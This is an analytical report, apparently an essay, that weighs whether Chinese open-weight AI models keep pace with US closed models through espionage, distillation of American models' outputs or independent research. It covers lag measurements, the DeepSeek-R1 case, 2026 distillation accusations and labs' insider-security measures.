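| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
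| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber, long attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Another way to measure the lag is to time how long open models take to catch up after a major advance. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era a closed lab jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did and close the gap. The researchers found that in each new era, open models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the era before. Three eras allow only two such comparisons, which is a weak basis for predicting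 the next one.

### Why the true gap is probably larger

All these lags start at a closed model's public release, but the company has had the model for longer. Epoch AI warns that the leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models. Even when they do, the release can come months after the announcement. OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. A rival that matched o3 four months after the release would have been almost eight months behind the announcement, though OpenAI had kept working on the model in between.

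Chinese labs also have unreleased models, which makes the correction smaller. But they seem to release the weights soon after a model is ready for customers. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights within eleven days, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Tuning to benchmarks also makes the gap look smaller. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train a model on similar problems or keep whichever version scores best. The score then rises faster than the model's general ability. This is harder to do with a private benchmark, whose questions are kept secret. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. Across 17 benchmarks, the lag in 2026 was roughly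 eight to ten months on private tests, compared with four to six on public ones.

A few biases may instead make private tests overstate the lag. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, whose software may degrade the answers slightly. AISI, which did not use the developers' own services, thinks its tests slightly underestimated open-weight models' abilities because it made no special effort to improve their performance. These effects are probably too small to cancel out a difference of four months, but they make the private results less exact.

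If part of the closeness comes from practising for tests, there is less of it for espionage to explain.

### Does a four-month lag look suspicious?

Suppose an American company releases a model that uses a new method, and four months later a Chinese lab releases one that is just as good. A large training run takes about three months, so if the lab learned of the method only from the American release, it had one month to identify, rebuild and test it. At the pace assumed earlier for a lab with a stolen method, preparation and training take twelve weeks each, or about five and a half months in total. On those figures the lab must have started about seven weeks before the American release, and an insider could have given it that head start.

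The spread of published techniques seems to support the suspicion of leaks. Techniques took a median of nine months to get from one lab's publication into another lab's model, so if open-weight models' scores catch up in four months, something faster than publication might be helping.

But a lab can match a score without copying the method behind it. A model can get better at mathematics through more data, a better design or longer reinforcement learning, so two labs can reach 150 on an index by different means. The argument from timing works only if the Chinese lab's progress depended on the American lab's.

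DeepSeek, for example, already had the central tool for R1 when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Raschka counts R1's 130-day lag from that date, but DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, seven months earlier. DeepSeek probably learned from OpenAI's release that this kind of training was worth spending more on.

Short lags are also common where nobody suspects a foreign government. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored within one point of each other on Epoch AI's index. Meta's closed model Muse Spark came out on 8 April with a score that Claude Opus 4.6 had first passed 62 days earlier. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, almost the same lag as Kimi K3.1 Pro two years later. These cases show that a lag of two months can arise without foreign spies, but they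 don't prove that labs make the same discoveries independently, because American companies hire each other's researchers.

Labs often don't need the three-month training run either, because they keep improving models they already have. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by changing some of K3's layers and training it further. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, according to NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to. That was 59 days after GLM-5.2. Both use the same 700-billion-weight base model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu attributed the whole improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial training tasks. A lab that updates its model every two or three months can respond to a rival's release in the next update.

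Companies also publish hints before a model's release, which is when the measured lag begins. Anyone who read OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 knew 117 days before the release that reasoning models could improve much further. That is much longer than the seven weeks needed in the calculation behind the suspicion of leaks. Distillation can begin on release day, and it affects only the later stages of training.

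Kimi K3 is harder to explain than K3.1 Pro because it was a new and much larger design. Moonshot launched it 84 days after GPT-5.5 came out. If training took three months, it began before anyone outside OpenAI could use GPT-5.5, so Moonshot couldn't have learned the basic recipe by studying that model. A leak is one possibility, but the main parts of K3's design that outsiders can identify were already public by March 2026, so Moonshot could have built those parts without any help from OpenAI. Outsiders can see much less of K3's data recipe and post-training, so if Moonshot used a stolen secret, it more likely did so there.

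### What pattern of lags would favour leaks?

If China downloads the American labs' research and code every night, as Andreessen says, the lag should be short. Suppose an American company settles on a method, trains a model for twelve weeks and tests it for eight before release. A Chinese lab that received the method on the first day and needed 24 weeks to use it would finish four weeks after the American release. If it received every new method this way, its lag should stay at around a month. The measured lags are mostly between two and eight months, and the true ones are probably longer.

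The lag counts against a continuous flow of secrets to a lab with enough chips to use them. It is weaker evidence against theft by a lab with too little compute, which might be a year behind without stolen methods and four months behind with them. The length of the lag alone therefore can't establish whether a lab stole secrets.

A change in the lag would be more informative than its length. Glitz and Meyersson learned a lot about East German espionage from what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. The equivalent would be a Chinese lab that kept up with one American company until the FBI arrested an insider there, and then fell behind that company but not the others. It would also be suspicious if a lab caught up quickly on abilities that depended on a rival's unpublished methods but slowly on abilities whose methods were public. It would be more suspicious still if a Chinese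 lab repeatedly matched particular advances before the American company had announced them.

The published data can't show the first pattern, because nobody has publicly identified an insider who supplied a Chinese lab or the dates when that person had access. Showing the second would require a list of which abilities depend on which unpublished methods, and only the American companies could make that list.

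Even with that information, small thefts would be hard to detect. Raschka's release-day lags for R1, K3 and K3.1 Pro are 130, 95 and 64 days, with a standard deviation of about 33 days. As a rough guide, an analyst would need five or six releases before an arrest and as many after it to reliably detect a two-month change in the lag, and about 90 on each side to detect a two-week change. A lab that releases four major models a year would take more than 40 years to produce both sets of 90.

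Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. The three lags fall steadily, which someone could read as growing access to American secrets, but Epoch AI's average rose slightly between its two studies, while AISI's lag in hacking fell during part of the same period. Cloutier and colleagues attribute faster catching up to labs reverse-engineering each other's advances, with some help from distillation.

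If Lohn was right in April 2026 that AI's usefulness for cyberattacks was giving China a stronger motive for theft, and spies have passed on much since then, the lag in hacking ability should have started to shrink. In December, AISI found that the lag "has broadly held" since July. But methods stolen after Lohn spoke had little time to reach Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which launched only about six months later. On the timetable above, a lab needs five and a half months to turn a stolen method into a new model.

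## Have unpublished methods turned up in open-weight models?

There seems to be no public case of an insider at a US lab passing on an unpublished training method that then appeared in a Chinese open-weight model. The prosecutions of Linwei Ding and other technology workers produced no evidence of one. When US companies and agencies accused Chinese labs of copying in 2026, they mostly meant distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is an alternative explanation for much of what people attribute to spying.

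### How anyone could tell

If a US lab keeps a better training method secret and a Chinese lab later uses the same method, that does little to prove the method leaked. Both labs work on the same problems and read the same papers, so the Chinese lab could have found it independently.

An arbitrary detail shared by two models would be much better evidence. Training a model involves many choices where several values work about equally well. If five such settings each have 20 equally good values, two teams choosing independently will agree on all five about once in 3.2 million attempts (20^5). A shared mistake would be equally strong evidence. Identical bugs were part of the evidence in one US trade secret case. Investigators would first have to check that neither team had taken the detail from published code.

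An arbitrary detail shared by two labs can be much stronger evidence of a leak than a shared general approach. In an invented example, an analyst starts with a 5 percent suspicion that a lab received a stolen method, then learns that both labs use the same general approach. If that would happen in 80 percent of cases with a leak and 40 percent of cases without one, the suspicion should rise only to about 10 percent. If the labs instead share an odd setting, which would happen in 30 percent of cases with a leak and 1 in 10,000 cases without one, the suspicion should rise above 99 percent.

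Dates can also help, because a lab that used a method before there was any public hint of it either found the method independently or had a source. The first hint may be a conference talk or newspaper story from months before the product's release, so the release date is often the wrong starting point.

A lab that discovers a method for itself usually produces failed versions first, whereas a lab with a good source can go straight to the version that works. Jeon, a former Samsung manager, reasoned this way about the chipmaker CXMT when it ordered a whole production line at once. But AI labs publish few of their failures, so an investigator would need a lab's internal records to tell whether it had no failed versions or just hadn't published them.

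Someone who passed on or received a method could also testify, but the public statements so far are much vaguer. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, told a House committee in April that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier models' weights. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, also repeated a joke among researchers at one US developer that it should call itself "the leading Chinese AI lab". Both came from *America's Superintelligence Project*, and neither specifies a model, a date or a recipient. He also told the committee that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Ding's thefts, though nothing at Ding's trial indicated that he had a handler.

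OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can recognise a stolen method more easily than outsiders can, since they know their own secrets and can download their competitors' models. They have accused Chinese labs of distillation in detail but haven't identified a stolen training method. This is some evidence that they haven't found one, but not strong evidence, because a company that recognised its own secret would have to reveal it to prove the theft, and would be admitting that its security had failed. A copied data recipe also wouldn't be visible in the weights.

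### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the best test case. OpenAI released the first of them, a preview of o1, on 12 September 2024 and kept most of its method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot launched Kimi k1.5. Both companies reported that their models did about as well as o1 in mathematics. Moonshot kept the weights of k1.5 private, so only R1 was open-weight.

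OpenAI had disclosed the general idea behind o1, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought, the written-out steps that come before an answer. Its published charts showed that o1's accuracy in a mathematics competition kept rising as the company spent more compute on this training, and as the model spent longer on each question. OpenAI also printed several complete chains of thought, in which the model identified a mistake and tried something else. It withheld the algorithm, the training data and the way it scored answers. It showed ordinary users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

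Part of the idea behind the unpublished method had already leaked to the press, where anyone could read it. In July 2024, two months before the announcement, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project code-named Strawberry. A source with inside knowledge compared it to STaR, a published method in which a model writes out solutions to problems and then trains on the ones that reached the right answer.

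DeepSeek's paper on R1 begins with an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it by giving its existing V3 base model problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers software could check. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek used GRPO, its own reinforcement learning method, to make well-rewarded answers more likely. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples at this stage. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent during training, and its answers grew much longer without any instruction to write more.

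R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand readable solutions before the reinforcement learning. It then used the improved model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 non-reasoning examples. It trained the V3 base model again on all of them and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, compared with 79.2 percent for the full version of o1.

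DeepSeek also described two approaches that failed. One was to reward each step of a solution as well as the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was right, and the model could learn to score well without solving the problem. The other was tree search, which Go-playing programs use to explore many possible continuations and pursue the promising ones. A text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and DeepSeek struggled to train a model to identify the promising continuations.

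These failures are modest evidence against a leak. OpenAI had published research in 2023 that favoured scoring each reasoning step, and many outsiders guessed that o1 depended on this or on tree search. A lab with a well-placed source at OpenAI could have asked whether o1 used either method before testing them. On the other hand, DeepSeek gave few details of the experiments, and a source might not have known enough to make them unnecessary.

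Almost everything DeepSeek needed was already public:

| Part of R1's training | Earlier public work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Having a model write out its reasoning | Google's research on chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 |
| Training a model on its own successful solutions | STaR, by researchers at Stanford and Google | March 2022 |
| Using reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers in mathematics | ReFT, by ByteDance | January 2024 |
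| Doing reinforcement learning without a second large model | DeepSeek's GRPO | February 2024 |
| Evidence that much more of this training pays off | OpenAI's o1 announcement | September 2024 |

The hint in the last row was probably the most valuable to DeepSeek, because putting a large share of its compute into reinforcement learning would have been a considerable risk before o1. DeepSeek acted on it quickly, putting a preview of its own reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI's.

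Other researchers have since tested the published recipe. ByteDance applied plain GRPO to an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights and at first reached only 30 percent on the AIME, below the 47 percent DeepSeek had reported for the same model. It reached 50 percent after making several changes, which it published in March 2025 as DAPO. DeepSeek had evidently left out some important details, or had not known which ones mattered. ByteDance's result shows that a lab could match DeepSeek's score using public knowledge, but not how DeepSeek achieved it.

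Moonshot's k1.5 followed the same broad plan as R1 but differed in the details. Moonshot used its own reinforcement learning algorithm, penalized needlessly long answers, and saved unfinished answers so that the model could continue them later. It also reported good results without tree search or scores for individual steps. These differences look more like the work of two teams developing the same hint than of two teams copying one method. Both Chinese labs had seen the same announcement at the same time, which could explain why they launched such similar models on the same day even if they didn't get their methods from a common source.

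Nobody outside OpenAI can apply the test of arbitrary details here, because OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, could make the comparison, and in January 2025 he wrote on X that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, but he was judging from DeepSeek's paper and might not have known about a leak. The public evidence favours independent work prompted by OpenAI's announcement, perhaps with some help from outputs from OpenAI's models.

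### How academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2

RoseTTAFold, the academic system that came close to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, is a useful comparison for R1 because nobody suspected espionage in its case. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 late in 2020 but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold came out.

According to Epoch AI, the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 started from the sequences of related proteins and used attention to work out which parts mattered to one another. They also knew that it predicted the whole shape in one process, with a final component built so that if the protein turns, the prediction turns with it. They lacked some details, including the formulas DeepMind used to score errors.

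In seven months, they used this outline and four weeks of training on 64 chips to come within about ten points of AlphaFold 2's score. The missing details may explain part of the gap.

DeepSeek had less time than the academics but much more money, and R1's recipe was simple once someone knew that it worked. R1 matched the full o1 on the AIME. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. R1's lower figure doesn't show that DeepSeek skipped the research, because it covers only training and not the experiments that came before, and because DeepSeek had a very efficient base model.

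Anthropic may have been much faster than either. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If so, DeepSeek's 130 days were slow by comparison, although Anthropic's researchers live near OpenAI's and could have heard more from them. These cases show that a lab can reproduce a secret method quickly without a spy, but not how often this happens, because failed attempts seldom become famous.

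### What a model's outputs can teach

In the original form of distillation, a small model learns to match all the probabilities that a larger one assigns to the possible next words. If the larger model gives "seven" a 70 percent chance and "eight" 20 percent, the small one learns both numbers. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough of these probabilities to train a model this way. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" now usually means training a model to predict a stronger model's finished answers.

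DeepSeek showed how much models can learn by imitation alone when it used the 800,000 examples from R1's training to improve smaller models that Alibaba had published. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained one of the smaller models with reinforcement learning and no examples from R1.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (mathematics competition) | MATH (other mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
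|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Alibaba model trained on R1's examples | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Same size, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Alibaba model trained on R1's examples | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Alibaba model trained on R1's examples | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Alibaba model trained on R1's examples | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

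On the AIME, a model trained to imitate a larger one scored 25.6 percentage points higher than a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. Through imitation, it could copy good habits, such as checking a result, that it would rarely have developed on its own. Smaller models benefited less because they lack the capacity to learn everything the larger model can do.

A lab can use a strong model's outputs for more than imitation. The model can invent training tasks, write the tests that check them, and clean up existing data. It can also grade another model's answers, which otherwise takes human experts or the lab's own scoring model. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help with its training software and its research into model architecture.

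However many answers a lab collects from another model, they won't show how many layers that model has, which optimiser trained it, where its data came from or which experiments failed. They also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model has to attempt problems itself because training makes its own good attempts more likely and its bad ones less likely. A lab can use another model's tasks and grades, but its own model has to produce the attempts. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the American open model Olmo 3, points out that this takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

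These limits help distinguish distillation from a leak. If a Chinese model writes like Claude or solves the same kinds of programming problems, its developer may have trained it on Claude's answers. But distillation couldn't explain why the model shared an unpublished architecture or an odd training setting with Claude.

### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation soon after R1 came out. In April 2025 the House select committee on China concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. Mahmood adds that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, often called itself ChatGPT. The name is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because the web already contained many ChatGPT answers, and V3 could have learned the name from them. When *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek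 denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledged that V3's web data contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

Outsiders have looked for traces of distillation by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI notes that such comparisons could suggest DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but isn't sure how strong this evidence is. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

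Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made new complaints in February 2026. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. In a memo to the House committee, OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. According to Mahmood's summary, OpenAI had seen behaviour consistent with distillation from several large Chinese developers and some university labs, as well as attempts from Russia.

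Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed almost four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 1 percent to DeepSeek. Anthropic said all three labs were targeting Claude's reasoning, programming or ability to use software tools. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

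Anthropic had good evidence about the requests, which passed through its own systems. It said data attached to them matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. But it didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. It also used the accusation to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

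The US government took up the complaint on 23 April 2026, in a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office. He accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He also argued that models built on such "fragile foundations" might be unreliable. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

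In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had generated nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Alibaba did not respond to the state-owned Global Times, whose report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian thought the accusation was meant to hold back China's progress. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

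Anthropic has made the largest accusations with published counts:

| Published | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | April to June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
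| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The September figures, from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), are hard to reconcile with the June count for Alibaba. The two differ by about 122 million exchanges. Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day, so Alibaba would have needed at least 41 days at that rate to make up the difference. Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier requests to Alibaba over the summer, or changed what it counts.

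An exchange also doesn't necessarily produce a training example. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also alleged that, over ten days, Moonshot quietly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training, according to Anthropic, but some of the traffic may not have improved its models.

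Within a week of Kimi K3's launch on 16 July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had carried out large-scale distillation and used banned Nvidia chips. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on his company's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers in several countries objected that nobody had presented evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). It offered no hard evidence linking the distillation to Moonshot, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation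 attack* (Johnson, 2026).

Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, had gone further on 8 September in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and said DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of distilled data. They thought the campaigns had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that doesn't accuse the government of ordering them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

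In July, China's commerce ministry replied on the industry's behalf that the accusations over K3 lacked evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that Washington was ignoring the "extremely short interval" between US and Chinese releases. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry denied the practice but called it widespread in both countries. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

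The ministry has a point about intervals, because a lab can't distil a model until it has access to it. But this only rules out distilling the latest model early in training. According to Anthropic, MiniMax took just a day to start collecting a new model's answers for its post-training.

The American account has some second-hand support from China. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" on which the country's labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut. Anthropic also calls the practice industrial espionage, but the accusations are not criminal charges, and the practice breaks the companies' terms of service without necessarily breaking the law. In the same paper, Anthropic asks Congress to clarify that such campaigns are illegal, which suggests that the law is not yet clear.

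### How much distillation helps

In February, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the accused labs Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens from their 16.4 million exchanges, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training, so this much text could, he wrote, "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. That is still only 1 to 3 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

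Even so, Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to what Chinese labs achieve after pretraining, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect on the time they take to catch up. A lab can't simply add Claude's answers to its data and expect a better model. Researchers have often found that outputs from a particular teacher model unexpectedly make the student model worse, so working out what to use is itself a research problem. He also thinks the Chinese labs' own reinforcement learning is excellent. He sees paying for another company's model as mainly a way to get more compute for labs that have money but can't buy enough chips.

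He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. That may be too strong, since DeepSeek needed only about five times as many examples, 800,000, to transform Alibaba's small models. 150,000 could noticeably improve one narrow skill, but DeepSeek seems to have spread its requests over several purposes, including grading answers and rewording replies to politically sensitive questions.

Epoch AI gives more weight to distillation. It weakly guesses that a lab could get close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It cites the Alibaba models trained on R1's examples, which did as well on graduate-level science questions as ordinary models with several times more pretraining. In mathematics the saving was more than a hundredfold, but a lab can save much more on one subject than on broad abilities. Olmo 3 beat comparable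 open models after training on six times fewer tokens. Its developers had made other improvements too, so Epoch AI treats six as an upper limit on the contribution from distillation. In another example, users preferred the full GPT-5 to its smaller version only about 56 percent of the time, although the smaller one plausibly has several times fewer weights.

Most of this evidence concerns small models that learned from much larger ones. It may not apply to Kimi K3, which is enormous and has less to gain from a teacher of similar ability. Epoch AI's guess conflicts with Lambert's doubts less than it first appears to, because Epoch AI is estimating the most a lab could save, while Lambert is asking how much distillation helps labs that already have good methods. If the saving were threefold, distillation would help a lab as much as the stolen threefold method in the earlier example.

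Both estimates predate the larger accusations. Using Lambert's figure for tokens per exchange, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, equal to 10 to 26 percent of the size of V3's pretraining data. Distillation on that scale could matter more than Lambert thought in February, even if Alibaba used only a fraction of those tokens. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it gives no figures.

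Even so, the US agencies overstate the role of distillation when they call it the core of Chinese AI. DeepSeek could not have learned multi-head latent attention from Claude's answers, and Moonshot could not have learned from them how to use the Muon optimiser to train a model with a trillion weights. American companies have adopted several such methods from Chinese labs, which they would have little reason to do if those labs had only learned to imitate American models.

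Mahmood, whose view is close to the agencies', argues that independent innovation would be very unlikely to keep Chinese models a consistent few months behind, whereas distillation naturally would. Other explanations fit at least as well. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in ability has stayed similar because the gap in compute has. Labs that learn from published papers would also lag behind. The lag has not been very consistent from one release to the next, either.

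Distillation could explain the parts of recent Chinese models that outsiders can't see. Zhipu credited artificial training tasks for part of GLM-5.3's improvement. Anthropic alleges that before the release, Zhipu's researchers built hacking challenges from public data on software flaws, collected solutions from another US company's model and had Claude grade them. This is compatible with Zhipu's account, which doesn't specify where the solutions came from. Anthropic also dates Moonshot's 23 million exchanges to between May and July 2026. K3 launched in mid-July, so Moonshot would have been doing its post-training during that period. If K3's data or post-training benefited from American work, those exchanges are a likelier source than an insider, because Anthropic has at least described evidence that they took place.

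## Would tighter secrecy slow the spread, and what would it cost?

Tighter secrecy could keep some of the US labs' unpublished methods from Chinese competitors for a few extra months, but it couldn't stop them from reading papers that others publish. It also slows the labs' own research, and some forms push talented people to leave the country.

### What companies do about insiders

AI companies have been hiring more people to catch spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data:

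| Company | Hired in 2024 | Hired in 2025 | Hired in 2026, to early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | No figure | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | No figure | No figure | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. At an average of $350,000, the 55 people Anthropic and OpenAI hired in 2026 would cost about $19 million a year, which is very little for companies of their size. The figures count new hires in a category that Revelio defines, and both companies have been growing fast. They are good evidence that the companies are more worried than in 2024, but not that more spies are trying to get in.

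Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. The company has recruited from US intelligence agencies for some of the jobs monitoring its employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI. Vetting should work better against the applicants with false identities whom Anthropic described to investors than against someone who joins honestly and later gives in to threats.

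Companies also limit how many employees know about each project. At OpenAI, turnstiles and "tented spaces" separate parts of the offices. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared office. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

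Limiting how many employees know a secret can help a great deal even if the company never identifies an agent. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are agents, spread at random. If 2,000 employees know a secret, an average of two agents will be among them. If 50 know it, the average falls to 0.05. The real benefit would be smaller, because a competent agent will try to join the most important project. Still, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people had access to secrets that only dozens needed, which suggests that the labs had plenty of room to improve in 2024.

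Software can log which files people open and flag unusual downloads. Google's software did not flag Linwei Ding's copying, but after someone else raised the alarm, the company used its logs to work out what he had taken. Logs are much less useful against an employee who memorises a method.

According to IANS, some companies have discussed the cruder precaution of not sending single men to conferences abroad. This would deny people opportunities because of their sex and marital status, and California bans employers from discriminating on either. The precaution also wouldn't have covered Jensen Huang, who was married. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that executives should learn to recognise manipulation and that other people need a way to intervene. By the time security staff object, he said, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen.

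In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also slowed publication, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If a Chinese lab can learn of a method only from Google's paper, and needs five and a half months to turn it into a model, the embargo would mean the lab has its model almost a year after Google first used the method, instead of about half a year.

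### Which attackers the labs claim to withstand

The usual scale for AI security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that a lab at each level could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
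| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The security level a lab needs against an insider working for a state depends on how much support the state provides. SL3 defences should stop an employee who acts alone, as Ding apparently did. But if the government also supplies hackers, money and specialised equipment, the lab needs SL4 or SL5.

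The best-known published standards are less ambitious than that. When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it said the standard should protect model weights from criminals, corporate spies and most employees, but it explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained the standard. In November 2026 it gave the Financial Times a list of precautions without claiming which attackers they would stop.

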